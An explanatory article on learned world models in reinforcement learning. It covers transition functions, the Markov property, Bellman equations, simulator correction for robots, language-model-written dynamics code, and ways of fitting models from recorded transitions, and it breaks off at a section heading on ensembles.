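# Learned world models in reinforcement learning: what a transition function is and how it is fitted from experience

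## What is a transition function?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act through trial and error, guided by rewards. Researchers call the program the agent and what it acts on the environment, which might be a game, a chemical plant, or the room a robot moves through. A transition function is the rule for how the environment changes. For each situation and action, it gives the next situation or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each possible next situation.

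Sometimes people know the transition function exactly. Each twist of a Rubik's cube always moves the same pieces in the same way, so a few lines of code can describe it. Nobody has such code for a robot hand turning a wet bar of soap, so the agent must act, record what happens and fit an approximation to the records. That approximation, usually together with a predictor of rewards, makes up a world model. The agent can practice inside the model, which helps when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous, but it may learn things that are true only in the model.

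### The decision problem

The usual framework for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, divides time into steps. At each step the environment is in some state, s, and the agent picks an action, a. Together, the state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. One step later the agent receives a reward, r, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state, s'. A run from a starting state to an ending, such as one game, is called an episode, though some tasks, such as controlling a chemical plant, have no natural end.

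The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, and the chapter includes even a robot's own motors, joints and sensors in it. So the robot's transition function has to cover how its arm responds to a voltage as well as how a cup responds to its arm.

The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards weighted down. The weights come from a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1:

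return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If every reward is 1 and the rewards never stop, this sum equals 1/(1 − γ). This is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter much to the return. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another has about 35% of its weight. The value function, v(s), is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy.

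*Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) defines the problem with six items: the states, the actions, the transition function, the reward function, the probabilities of the starting states and the discount factor. The agent has to find the policy, so it is not on the list.

When the outcome of an action is certain, the transition function is an ordinary function, s' = f(s, a), which gives the next state s' for a state s and action a. When the outcome is uncertain, the transition function is a conditional probability, P(s' | s, a), the probability of s' given s and a. For any one state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. The certain case is a special case of this, in which a single next state has probability 1.

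### A robot with two states

The chapter's own small example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go back to its base to recharge, though with a high charge it never bothers to recharge. Searching drains the battery. If the battery dies during a search, a person has to rescue the robot, which costs a reward of −3, and the robot starts the next step fully charged. Sutton and Barto leave the probabilities as letters. With some illustrative numbers in their place, the transition function is this:

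| Charge now | Action | Charge next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.8 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.2 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high (after rescue) | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

Nothing else about the robot's surroundings matters to the problem. But tables like this grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as Moerland and colleagues note. Ten sensors that each distinguish 100 levels already give 10²⁰ states, so a formula is preferable for anything physical.

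### A cart on a track

Picture a cart on a straight track. Its state has two parts, the position x and the velocity v, and the action a is a push, positive to the right and negative to the left. The rule is

x' = x + v
v' = 0.9v + 0.5a

In each step, the cart moves by its current velocity, friction removes a tenth of that velocity, and the push changes the velocity by half its strength in the direction of the push. Suppose the cart starts at rest at position 0, and the agent pushes right twice and then left, each time with strength 1.

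| Step | x | v | a | x' | v' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45 | 0.855 − 0.5 = 0.355 |

Each row starts from the result of the row above, so the final state is f(f(f(s, a₁), a₂), a₃). The first push changes the velocity immediately but doesn't change the position until the next step. This is a small example of the delay between an action and its effect that makes reinforcement learning hard.

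### The Markov property

In an MDP, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so knowing the earlier history does not improve the prediction. This is called the Markov property. A single photograph of a ball in flight lacks this property because it shows the ball's position but not its speed or direction. A second photograph taken a moment earlier would help predict the ball's next position, so the first does not contain the whole state.

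The same failure occurs with the cart if the agent sees only x. At x = 0.5, the cart's velocity may be 0.95 or −0.95, so its next position may be 1.45 or −0.45, and no function of x and a can give both answers. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the Markov property as a requirement on the state, and the usual remedy is to add information to the state. For the cart, two successive positions and the push between them are enough. After step 3, the position has changed by 1.45 − 0.5 = 0.95, which was the old velocity, so the new velocity is 0.9 × 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.355, as in the table.

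The problem appears in a task from a 1990 report by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, described in cybertronai's *pole-balance-non-markov*. A controller must balance a pole on a moving cart while it sees the cart's position and the pole's angle but neither velocity. With video input, a common fix is to stack a few recent frames into one input. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports that earlier programs for a car-racing game did this. Harder cases, where the agent must infer the state from images, need a learned summary of the past.

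### Where the transition function enters

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. The Bellman equation states the relation exactly. For a policy that always picks action a in state s, it is

v(s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) × [ r(s, a, s') + γ v(s') ]

where the sum runs over every possible next state s'. (If the policy picks actions at random, one averages over the actions as well.) The bracket holds the reward for a particular transition plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. P is the transition function, and its job is to weight the brackets: outcomes that happen often count for more.

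Take the can-collecting robot with γ = 0.9 and the policy "search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low". The equation gives one line for each state:

v(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(high) + 0.2 v(low)]
v(low) = 0 + 0.9 v(high)

The two equations have one solution, v(high) ≈ 16.9 and v(low) ≈ 15.3. If the robot instead searches in both states, its expected reward on a low charge is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0. The values fall to about 14.4 and 11.3, so recharging is better.

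That verdict depends on one entry in the table, the probability that the battery survives a search on low charge. If it were 0.9 instead of 0.6, constant searching would be worth about 17.6 from the high state, more than recharging, which would stay at 16.9 because it never involves searching on low charge. An agent that planned with 0.9 when the true probability was 0.6 would therefore choose constant searching, expecting 17.6 but receiving 14.4.

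### Learning without the function, and with it

An agent can nevertheless learn to act well with no transition function at all. Q-learning, the best-known method of this sort, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each real step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state, and α is a small step size such as 0.1. Suppose the robot searches on low charge, collects two cans and ends the step still on low charge. If Q(low, search) was 10 and the largest Q-value in the low state is 15, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 15 = 15.5, and Q(low, search) moves a tenth of the way there, to 10.55.

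This calculation does not use the number 0.6. But over many searches, about 60% of the updates will use the "still low" outcome and 40% the rescue, so the estimate drifts towards the average that P would give in the Bellman equation. As Martin (2026) says in the university lecture *Sample efficiency I*, Q-values incorporate the transition probabilities implicitly. Methods that learn a policy or values in this way are model-free, and those that use a model of the transitions are model-based.

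Q-learning needs a lot of experience because it learns about an action by taking it many times. Martin says reinforcement learning usually needs millions of steps. With a model, an agent can also predict what an action would do without taking it. In the cart's third step, the agent pushed left and cannot go back to try pushing right. But it can use f to calculate that a push to the right would have led to the same position, 1.45, with a velocity of 1.355 instead of 0.355, and that one step later the cart would have been at 2.805 instead of 1.805.

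Moerland and colleagues define a model as "reversible access" to the dynamics, meaning that the agent can query any state and action, in any order, as often as it likes. In the real world, it must continue from the state its last action led to. A model also remains useful when the task changes. If the reward for the cart first favours stopping at x = 10 and then at x = −10, the old Q-values are useless, but the transition function f is as accurate as before.

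The boundary between model-free and model-based programs is not sharp. Many model-free programs store past transitions in a replay buffer and learn from each one repeatedly, and Moerland and colleagues call the line between such a buffer and a table-based model thin. However, a buffer can only repeat transitions that have already happened, while a fitted formula also gives predictions, possibly wrong, for states the agent has never visited. Moerland and colleagues reserve "model-based reinforcement learning" for programs that learn a policy or value function in addition to using a model, while Martin's lecture also includes programs that only plan with a learned model at each step. The wider definition is more useful because a faulty model causes problems for both kinds of program.

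### Distributions and samples

A model of an uncertain environment can be a distribution model or a sample model. For the robot searching with low charge, a distribution model returns both possible outcomes with their probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. A sample model returns one outcome, drawn with those probabilities, so repeating the query may give the other. A distribution model can also generate samples, but estimating the probabilities from a sample model takes many draws.

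Sample models are often much easier to write than distribution models. A short program can simulate an afternoon's queue at a post office, but the probability of every possible queue at five o'clock is much harder to calculate. Sample models are also enough for many purposes. The sum in the Bellman equation requires the full distribution, but a Q-learning update needs only one next state, which can come from a model or from the real environment.

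A fitted model may instead return the average next state. This is harmless for the cart, because each action leads to only one next state. It fails in Martin's example, where an action sends the agent left or right at random. The average next state is then in the middle, where the agent never goes.

### From transition function to world model

A transition function predicts states but not rewards, so an agent cannot learn what to do from it alone. A world model adds whatever else is needed to simulate the task: a reward predictor, often a predictor of when the episode ends, and, where the agent receives images, an encoder that turns each image into a compact state. As Moerland and colleagues remark, the reward is usually the easy part because it adds only one more number to predict.

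Control engineers were fitting models of machines to data, a practice called system identification, before machine learning adopted the term "world model". In 1990 Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning in Markovian and Non-Markovian Environments* described a pair of interacting recurrent networks (networks with a memory of their own earlier activity) and ways to combine a model with a controller. Many accounts credit Schmidhuber with bringing the term into machine learning that year, but Thrun, Möller and Linden also used it in the title of *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990). Their program built its model step by step by interacting with an unknown environment, then improved a proposed plan by gradient descent through a chain of copies of the model.

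The phrase "world model" became common after Ha and Schmidhuber used it as the title of a 2018 paper, which they presented as a distillation of work from 1990 to 2015. They trained a small controller on top of a large network that predicted the next compressed image from the current one, the action and a memory of the past. Their usage was looser than the one above, because in the car-racing task the world model had no access to the reward, which only the controller received. The phrase is now used even more loosely, and also covers systems like Google DeepMind's Genie 3, introduced in August 2025, which turns a text prompt into a scene that a user can explore in real time.

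## When are the dynamics written down, and when are they learned?

An agent needs a transition function that it can query, and how much of that function must be learned from data depends on how much people already know about the environment. They may know the rules exactly, as in chess, or know the equations but not the constants in them. They may understand the physics of some parts of a machine but not others, or know nothing that they could write as a formula. The less they know, the more data the agent needs, and the less anyone can trust the model in situations the data don't cover.

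### Exact rules

In chess, the rules are the transition function. A short program takes a position and a legal move and returns the next position, and it makes no errors however many moves ahead it runs. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, looks ahead using rules its programmers supplied, while its successor, MuZero, has to learn them.

An agent can know the exact rules of a game and still not know how to play it well. A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves, so five moves by each side can unfold in about 30¹⁰ ways, or 600 trillion, far too many to examine. The rules also don't determine which reply the opponent will choose. So although AlphaZero is given the rules, it still needs reinforcement learning to learn which moves to examine and which positions are good.

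In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested whether that training is necessary when the rules exist as source code. They used a coding agent, meaning a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) that can read files, write programs and run them. The agent read an environment's source code, including its transition and reward functions, and wrote a policy as an ordinary program. It then tested the policy, examined the failures and revised the code, within a limit of 1,600 episodes. The finished program received the same observations as the reinforcement learning agents and ran without calling the language model.

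Across 16 scenarios, including StarCraft battles, grid mazes and simulated walking robots, these programs outscored the model-free baselines in all but one, a battle of eight marines against nine. The largest savings in experience came in the mazes. In DoorKey, the player must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The coding agent used 1,789 steps to reach an 80% success rate, while DreamerV3, which learns its world model from scratch, needed 400,000. On a two-legged walker the saving was much smaller, 529,773 steps against 633,333 for the model-free baseline.

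The DoorKey numbers reflect both the effect of knowing the transition function and everything GPT-6 Astra learned before it saw the task. Zhang and colleagues also ran the same agent without the source code, giving it only task descriptions and public documentation of the interface. The agent scored higher with the code in eight scenarios, the same in five and lower in three. DoorKey was one of the ties, with a perfect score either way, although the code may still have saved steps.

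Having the source code helped more when experience was less informative. In one test, the agent had to write a policy for a simulated kitchen robot, and its only experience was a set of recordings, few of which showed the whole task completed. Its programs scored 96.2 with the source code and 40.9 without it. The recorded rewards showed that the robot had made progress but not which object it had put in the right place, and the code supplied the missing definition.

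The agent could read the equations of motion in two sets of simulated tasks, but this was not enough for precise movement. On running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, again from recordings, its programs averaged 59.9 on a scale where 100 marks an expert, against 80.6 for the best reinforcement learning method listed. On the Adroit tasks, which involve a simulated hand, they averaged 17.4, while plain imitation of the recordings scored 34.8. Even an agent that knows exactly what a torque does to a joint must still choose thousands of torques in a row, and no short set of if-then rules seems to do that well for a running body.

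These experiments also had an exact model, which the physical world does not offer, because the agent read the code of the same environment in which its policies were tested. Zhang and colleagues consider the method best suited to simulators and software systems, and warn that policies could be unreliable if the available model differs from the actual environment.

### Known equations, unknown constants

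Physical machines come without source code, but engineers often know the form of the equations. Suppose they know that the cart from the earlier example obeys

x' = x + v
v' = cv + ka

but do not know the friction factor c or the push strength k. Here system identification means estimating those two constants from recorded behaviour. Three recorded steps are enough here. In the first, a push of strength 1 takes the cart from rest to a velocity of 0.5, so k = 0.5. In the second, the same push takes the velocity from 0.5 to 0.95, so 0.5c + 0.5 = 0.95 and c = 0.9. The third step serves as a check, and the two constants do reproduce its recorded velocity of 0.355. Real sensors are noisy, so engineers record many more steps and choose the constants that make the squared errors smallest overall.

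Every constant has to affect the recorded motion, or it can't be estimated. If the cart had started each recorded step from rest, the data would have determined k but not c.

When the form of the equations is known, the fitted model works far from the data. The cart never went beyond position 1.45 in these recordings, yet the fitted equations are just as accurate at position 1,000. But this holds only while the form is right. Suppose the motor cannot push harder than strength 2, so that a command of 4 takes the cart from rest to a velocity of 1, not 2. No value of k fits both this and the gentle push. The least-squares fit is k ≈ 0.26, which predicts the strong push fairly well (1.06) but gives 0.26 for the gentle one, where the true velocity is 0.5. The model predicted the gentle push correctly before the strong push was added to the data.

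According to the review *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), errors in the form of a simulator's equations, rather than in their constants, are the hardest part of making the simulator match a robot.

### The gap between a simulator and a robot

Robotics researchers usually train policies in a simulator, because a simulated robot can fall a million times without damage. The simulator is a written model, and it is approximate: it typically treats the robot's limbs as perfectly rigid and reduces friction to a simple law. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company's account of its own simulation technology, lists other sources of error, including uncertain weights and shapes, cameras that differ from their specifications, and cables and packaging that deform in ways simple models miss.

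One response to an inaccurate simulator is domain randomization, which means training the policy in many versions of the simulator that vary properties such as mass and friction, in the hope that the real robot falls within the range they cover. The resulting policy is cautious, because it must work for every plausible robot and so cannot make full use of the actual one. Another response is to keep the parts of the physics that can be trusted and learn the rest from data.

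The classic example is *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which used ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog. ANYmal's limbs turn on good bearings and behave much as textbook mechanics predicts. Its 12 joint motors are different because each one drives its joint through a spring, behind several layers of electronics and software that add delays. An earlier hand-written model of such a motor had nearly a hundred parameters.

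Hwangbo and colleagues kept the equations for the robot's limbs and replaced the motor model with a small neural network. At each simulated step, the policy picks a target position for each joint. The network takes the joint's velocity and its distance from the target, now and at two moments in the previous 0.02 seconds, and predicts the torque that the motor will produce. The rigid-body simulator then computes the next state from the 12 torques, gravity, and the contact between feet and ground. The network doesn't have to learn what happens when a foot hits the floor, because the simulator's equations cover that.

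This left very little to learn. With all 12 motors recording at once, less than four minutes on the robot gave more than a million samples. The network's average torque error was 0.740 newton-metres, against 3.55 for a model that assumed a perfect motor. On motions from the trained policies, which differed from those in the network's training data, the error rose by about 30%, to 0.966. The network also slowed the simulator from about 900,000 steps a second for the rigid-body part alone to nearly 500,000, still about a thousand times faster than real time.

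The choice of motor model largely determined whether a policy worked on the real robot. Policies trained with the perfect-motor model, or with a hand-written model that the team had tuned for more than a week, fell before completing one step. Policies trained with the network walked, ran at 1.5 metres a second (the robot's previous record was 1.2) and got up from falls. Randomization also helped: the masses from the design drawings could be off by about 20%, so the researchers trained on 30 variants of the robot.

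### Learning a correction from the robot itself

Hwangbo and colleagues needed torque measurements, which many robots cannot supply. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, used only recorded states and actions, from a humanoid robot called the Unitree G1. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements taken from video, then ran these policies on the robot and recorded the results. Next they set the simulator to a recorded state, applied the recorded action, and compared the simulated next state with the real one. From these differences they trained a correction Δ that changes the action before it enters the simulator:

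f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a)) ≈ f_real(s, a)

Suppose the simulator uses a push strength of 0.5 for the cart, but the real motor delivers only 0.4. The correction is then Δ = −0.2a, so a command of 1 becomes 0.8 in the simulator and produces a change of 0.4, as in reality. A policy trained in the corrected simulator learns to give commands 1.25 times as large. Gao and colleagues then removed the correction before running the policy on the robot, since the robot's motors are already weak.

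The alternative is to correct the simulator's output, adding a learned term to the predicted next state. This is more flexible. If the cart's wheels slipped, so that x' = x + 0.95v, no change to the current push could repair the prediction of x', while a correction to the output could. But the flexibility makes it easier to fit quirks of the data. Gao and colleagues compared the approaches by letting a second simulator play the part of reality and measuring how far the simulated body drifted from the recorded one, in millimetres:

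| Adjustment to the first simulator | After 0.25 s | After 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 | 80.8 |
| System identification | 19.4 | 77.6 |
| Learned correction to the next state | 24.4 | 68.1 |
| Learned correction to the action | 19.9 | 37.9 |

System identification adjusted the trunk's mass and balance point and the settings of 23 joint controllers, but it hardly helped. On the hardest movements, policies retrained after system identification followed the target movement with errors of 165 mm, compared with 148 mm for policies with no adjustment and 129 mm for policies retrained with the action correction.

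Collecting data on the real G1 was much harder. Correcting all 23 joints would have taken more than 400 recorded clips, and the violent movements overheated the motors and broke two robots. The team therefore corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 clips. This reduced the error on a kick from 61.2 to 50.2 mm, and on a movement not in the data from 159 to 112 mm. On the real robot they compared the method only with an uncorrected policy, so the evidence that it beats system identification comes from simulators.

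Such corrections usually assume that a short list of numbers describes the state. When the robot has only camera images, *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals* (2025) proposes learning a compact model of the simulator and then training the correction on that model.

### Nothing given

Sometimes nobody can write down even part of the transition function, because there is no usable formula for things such as how dough folds or what a camera will show next. A general-purpose model, usually a neural network, then has to learn all of the dynamics from recorded transitions.

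For the cart, such a network would receive x, v and a as three unlabelled numbers and would have to learn that velocity adds to position and that position has no effect on velocity. If the recordings covered positions from 0 to 10, it could be accurate in that range and badly wrong at 1,000. However, the network does not assume equations that the real cart might not follow, so it would learn the motor's limit as long as the recordings included strong pushes.

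A learned model also depends on what the agent can observe. *World Translation* (2026) points out that most such models assume recent history is enough to infer any hidden factors that matter. If somebody puts a load on the cart, the network can detect it only from the cart's sluggish response.

| What people know | Data needed | Outside the data | Can people read it? | Speed | Contact and friction |
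|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | None | Correct | Yes | Usually fast | Exact, where the rules include them |
| Equations but not constants | Little | Good while the form is right | Yes | Fast | Only as the equations describe them |
| Part of the physics | Little to moderate | Physics holds, learned part may not | Partly | Slower than physics alone | Learned part can absorb some errors |
| Nothing | Most | Unreliable | Rarely | Depends on the network's size | Only if the data contain them |

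Contact is difficult for every approach except exact rules. A foot a millimetre above the floor and a foot touching it are almost the same state, but the forces are very different. A network tends to smooth over this jump in force, while a written simulator reproduces it but may get the friction wrong. It makes sense to write down the parts of the dynamics one knows with confidence and learn the rest, so that data are needed only for what the equations leave out.

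### Learned models written as code

A learned model can still be readable if a language model writes it as a program. An ordinary computer then runs the code, so the same state and action always give the same prediction, and a person can inspect the rule that produced it.

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, learned the transition function as a Python program for small grid games. Their agent first acts at random, for as few as ten steps. It then shows a language model some of the recorded transitions and asks for a Python function that reproduces them. If the function gets any recorded transition wrong, the agent sends the failures back for debugging, for up to 50 rounds. Many programs can fit a few dozen transitions, so the agent also requires one in which the goal is reachable. It then tries to reach the goal, and a failed attempt gives evidence that the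 program is wrong. The method assumes that the game is deterministic and that the agent sees the full state. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps on one of the test games, a box-pushing puzzle with two boxes. Tang and colleagues also found that, in a related game, the agent could edit its old code instead of starting again.

A program that simply lists the result of every recorded state and action fits the records perfectly but predicts nothing new. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) built programs for text-based games and websites, and therefore accepted a repair only if it improved predictions on recordings set aside for this check. They also found that adding a memory for exact wording made the programs reproduce the environment's text more faithfully but made them less useful for choosing actions. Much of the text is the same whichever action the agent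 takes, so predicting it correctly does not help the agent choose.

For physical tasks, *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) returned to system identification. A language model proposes six forms for the law, a numerical optimizer fits the constants of each, and the system keeps the form that best predicts unseen recordings. Earlier systems had asked the language model for form and constants together. On a simulated two-jointed arm, all of those that Bai and Xiong tested wrote a rule that ignored the joints and let the fingertip move freely across the plane, an error that no choice of constants could fix. Across four control tasks, planning with the new programs succeeded 91.8% of the time, against 96.2% when the same planner used the true simulator. Contact was again the obstacle. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block, success was only 12.8% until the language model wrote separate contact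 routines and debugged them on simple test scenes, which raised it to 92.3%.

A strong enough language model may not need to write out a full model of its environment. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, Rodionov (2026) gave coding agents 25 video games with undisclosed rules from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Agents that had to maintain a runnable model and replay past moves through it scored highest in every setting of the main study, sometimes narrowly, but they used far more computation. In a follow-up with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, an agent that kept only plain-text notes finished every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, though it could still write small throwaway scripts to test ideas.

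## How is a transition function fitted to recorded experience?

Each time the agent acts, it can record the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Fitting a transition function to these records is a supervised learning problem, with the state and action as the input and the next state as the correct output. Nobody has to label the data, because the environment supplies the next state after each action.

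The same records can also train the backward and inverse models that Moerland and colleagues describe. A backward model predicts the states that could have led to a given state, and an inverse model predicts the action that connects two states. Forward models are by far the most common, because an agent can use them to look ahead.

### Counting

If there are only a few states, the model is a table, and counting fills it in:

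P(s' | s, a) ≈ (times s' followed s and a) / (times the agent took a in s)

Suppose the can-collecting robot has searched ten times on a low charge, and the battery survived seven times and died three times. The table then lists a survival probability of 0.7, although the true value in the earlier example was 0.6. If the probability of survival is p, the chance of the recorded sequence is p⁷(1 − p)³. This is largest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.0022, compared with 0.0018 at p = 0.6. Choosing the model that makes the recorded outcomes most probable is called maximum-likelihood fitting, and most of the methods below do this with more complicated formulas.

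Estimates from small counts can be badly wrong. After only three searches, there is a 22% chance that the battery survived all three, in which case the table gives survival a probability of 1. An agent planning with that table would wrongly choose never to recharge. It would make the same mistake with any estimate above about 0.86, but after ten searches the chance of such an estimate is only about 5%. For an action the agent has never tried, the formula gives zero divided by zero. A table also cannot generalise from records at 30% charge to predict what happens at 31%.

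### Fitting a line

A linear model generalises because the same few constants apply to every state. Suppose the cart's velocity sensor is slightly noisy and the agent has three records. The model is again v' = cv + ka, with c and k fitted by least squares.

| v | a | Recorded v' | Fitted model | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.43 | 1.42 | 1.4 |

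Each record gives an equation, such as 1.43 = c + k. Multiplying each equation by its value of v and adding the results gives 2c + k = 2.31. Doing the same with a gives c + 2k = 1.95. The solution is c = 0.89 and k = 0.53, so the fitted model is v' = 0.89v + 0.53a. The true constants are 0.9 and 0.5.

The fitted constants match the records better than the true ones do, with squared errors that add up to 0.0003 instead of 0.0017, because least squares has partly fitted the sensor's noise. More records would reduce this effect slowly, since a hundred times as many cut the typical error in the constants to about a tenth.

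If the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width, least squares is a maximum-likelihood method, because the constants with the smallest squared error also make the records most probable.

Few machines follow the same linear rule in every state. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, found that a linear model could not capture the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, well enough to control it. Control engineers often fit a linear model only around the current state, plan with it and then discard it. This works because a small piece of a curve is nearly straight, but they have to keep fitting new models and never build one that uses all the data.

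### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process keeps all the records instead of reducing them to a few constants. To predict the outcome of a new input, it combines the recorded outcomes, giving more weight to those whose inputs are similar to the new one. It also gives an error bar, which is wider the further the new input is from the recorded ones.

The arithmetic is simple with one record. Say that a push of 1 took the cart from rest to a velocity of 0.5, and that before seeing any data the process predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for every push. A common measure of the similarity between two pushes a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2). If the sensor is perfect, then

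prediction = similarity × 0.5
standard deviation = √(1 − similarity²)

For a push of 1, the prediction is 0.5 with no uncertainty. For a push of 1.5, it is 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.47. For a push of 4, the similarity is almost zero, so the prediction falls back to 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The true answer is 2, so this prediction is badly wrong, but the wide error bar indicates that it is unreliable. In an illustration by Moerland and colleagues, a process with three data points extrapolates wrongly at one end of its range, and its error bars reveal most but not all of the problem. With ten points, it mostly matches the true curve.

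Gaussian processes work very well when data are scarce. On the simplest task Chua and colleagues tried, swinging up a pole on a cart, a Gaussian-process method slightly outperformed their neural networks. But its computation grows with the cube of the number of records, so Chua and colleagues could not run it on their larger tasks. The usual similarity measures also assume that the dynamics are smooth, which is false when a foot hits the floor. In *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning*, Nagabandi, Kahn and colleagues (2017) used neural networks on a task with 49 dimensions, whereas the largest task they could find for PILCO, a leading Gaussian-process method, had 11.

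### Neural networks

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable weights, more than a hundred thousand in the networks Chua and colleagues used. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in the direction that reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The simplest loss is squared error, as in least squares.

Nagabandi and colleagues trained their network to predict the change in the state rather than the next state:

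s' = s + f(s, a)

A cart that moves at about 1 metre a second and is recorded 100 times a second changes position by only about 0.01 metres per step. On a 10-metre track, a network that copied the old position would be wrong by about a thousandth of the track's length, so its loss would look very low even though it had learned nothing about how the cart moves. If the network is instead trained to predict the change in position, predicting no change gives an error as large as the target.

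They also normalised the data by subtracting the mean of each quantity and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the choice of units affects how much each quantity counts in the loss. Suppose a robot's joint angles vary by about 0.5 and its joint velocities by about 20. An error of 10% contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the loss for an angle and 2² = 4 for a velocity, 1,600 times as much, so training would mostly improve the velocity predictions. Normalised inputs also make training faster, because no single large input dominates the sums inside the network. The angles 359° and 1° are almost the same position but very different numbers, so Chua and colleagues gave the network the sine and cosine of each angle.

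### When one action has two outcomes

Suppose part of the cart's track is damp. Half the time the wheels grip, and a push of 1 from rest gives a velocity of 0.5. The other half they slip, and the same push gives 0.1. A network trained on squared error has to output one velocity. If it predicts 0.5, its average squared error is (0² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.08. If it predicts 0.3, the error is (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. Training therefore leads to a prediction of 0.3, a velocity this push never produces.

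*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (Wang, Cai and Hong, 2026) proves that squared error can identify only the average outcome, and even a correct average can mislead an agent that looks further ahead. In the paper's example, the next state is the square of the current one plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Starting from 0, the average next state is 0, and applying the model to 0 again gives 0. But the true average after two steps is 1, because the noise moves the state away from 0 and squaring makes deviations in either direction positive.

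The usual remedy is a network that outputs two numbers for each part of the state, a mean μ and a variance σ², which together describe a Gaussian (a bell curve). The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this curve gives to the recorded outcome. Leaving out constants, it is

loss = (s' − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted spread, and the second penalizes a spread that is wider than necessary. On the damp track, μ = 0.3 and every error is 0.2, so the loss is 0.04/σ² + log σ². The loss is 0.04 at σ² = 1, about −0.6 at σ² = 0.01, and about −2.2 at its minimum, where σ² = 0.04. The prediction therefore becomes 0.3 plus or minus 0.2. If σ² is fixed at 1, the loss reduces to squared error.

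The Gaussian now has the right width, but its peak is still at 0.3. Chua and colleagues consider a Gaussian reasonable when the randomness has a single peak. If the model has to represent the two outcomes separately, it needs a mixture of Gaussians or a network that generates samples.

Chua and colleagues noticed that the model's variance output sometimes fell to zero or grew extremely large for states unlike the training data, so they confined it to the range it took on the training data.

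A small change to the loss can make the predicted variance useless. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, rebuilt the Robotic World Model, Li, Krause and Hutter's learned simulator of the ANYmal robot, and found that the released code replaced the Gaussian loss with the squared error of a sample drawn from the predicted Gaussian. On the damp track, this would give an average loss of 0.04 + σ², which is smallest when σ is zero, so training would shrink the predicted spread to zero instead of fitting it to the data. On synthetic data with known noise, Singh found that the released loss produced a spread 22 times too small, while the Gaussian loss recovered it almost exactly. A follow-up paper on the same simulator had interpreted the low variance as a sign that the environment had little randomness.

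### Randomness and missing data

The predicted variance covers only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much data the agent collects. On the damp track, a thousand more records would still give 0.3 plus or minus 0.2. A model can also be uncertain because it lacks data, which is called epistemic uncertainty. If the agent has never pushed with strength 4, the model is uncertain about the result, but a few trials would remove most of that uncertainty. A model can have high epistemic uncertainty even in an environment with no randomness.

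What counts as randomness depends on what the state includes. If the cart had a moisture sensor, some of the slipping might become predictable.

This distinction matters when an agent chooses where to explore. Chua and colleagues note that an agent drawn to uncertain outcomes in general could keep returning to places like the damp track, where it has nothing left to learn. It should instead seek places where it lacks data. A single network's predicted variance can't reliably identify them, because it can take any value far from the recorded data.

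### Ensembles

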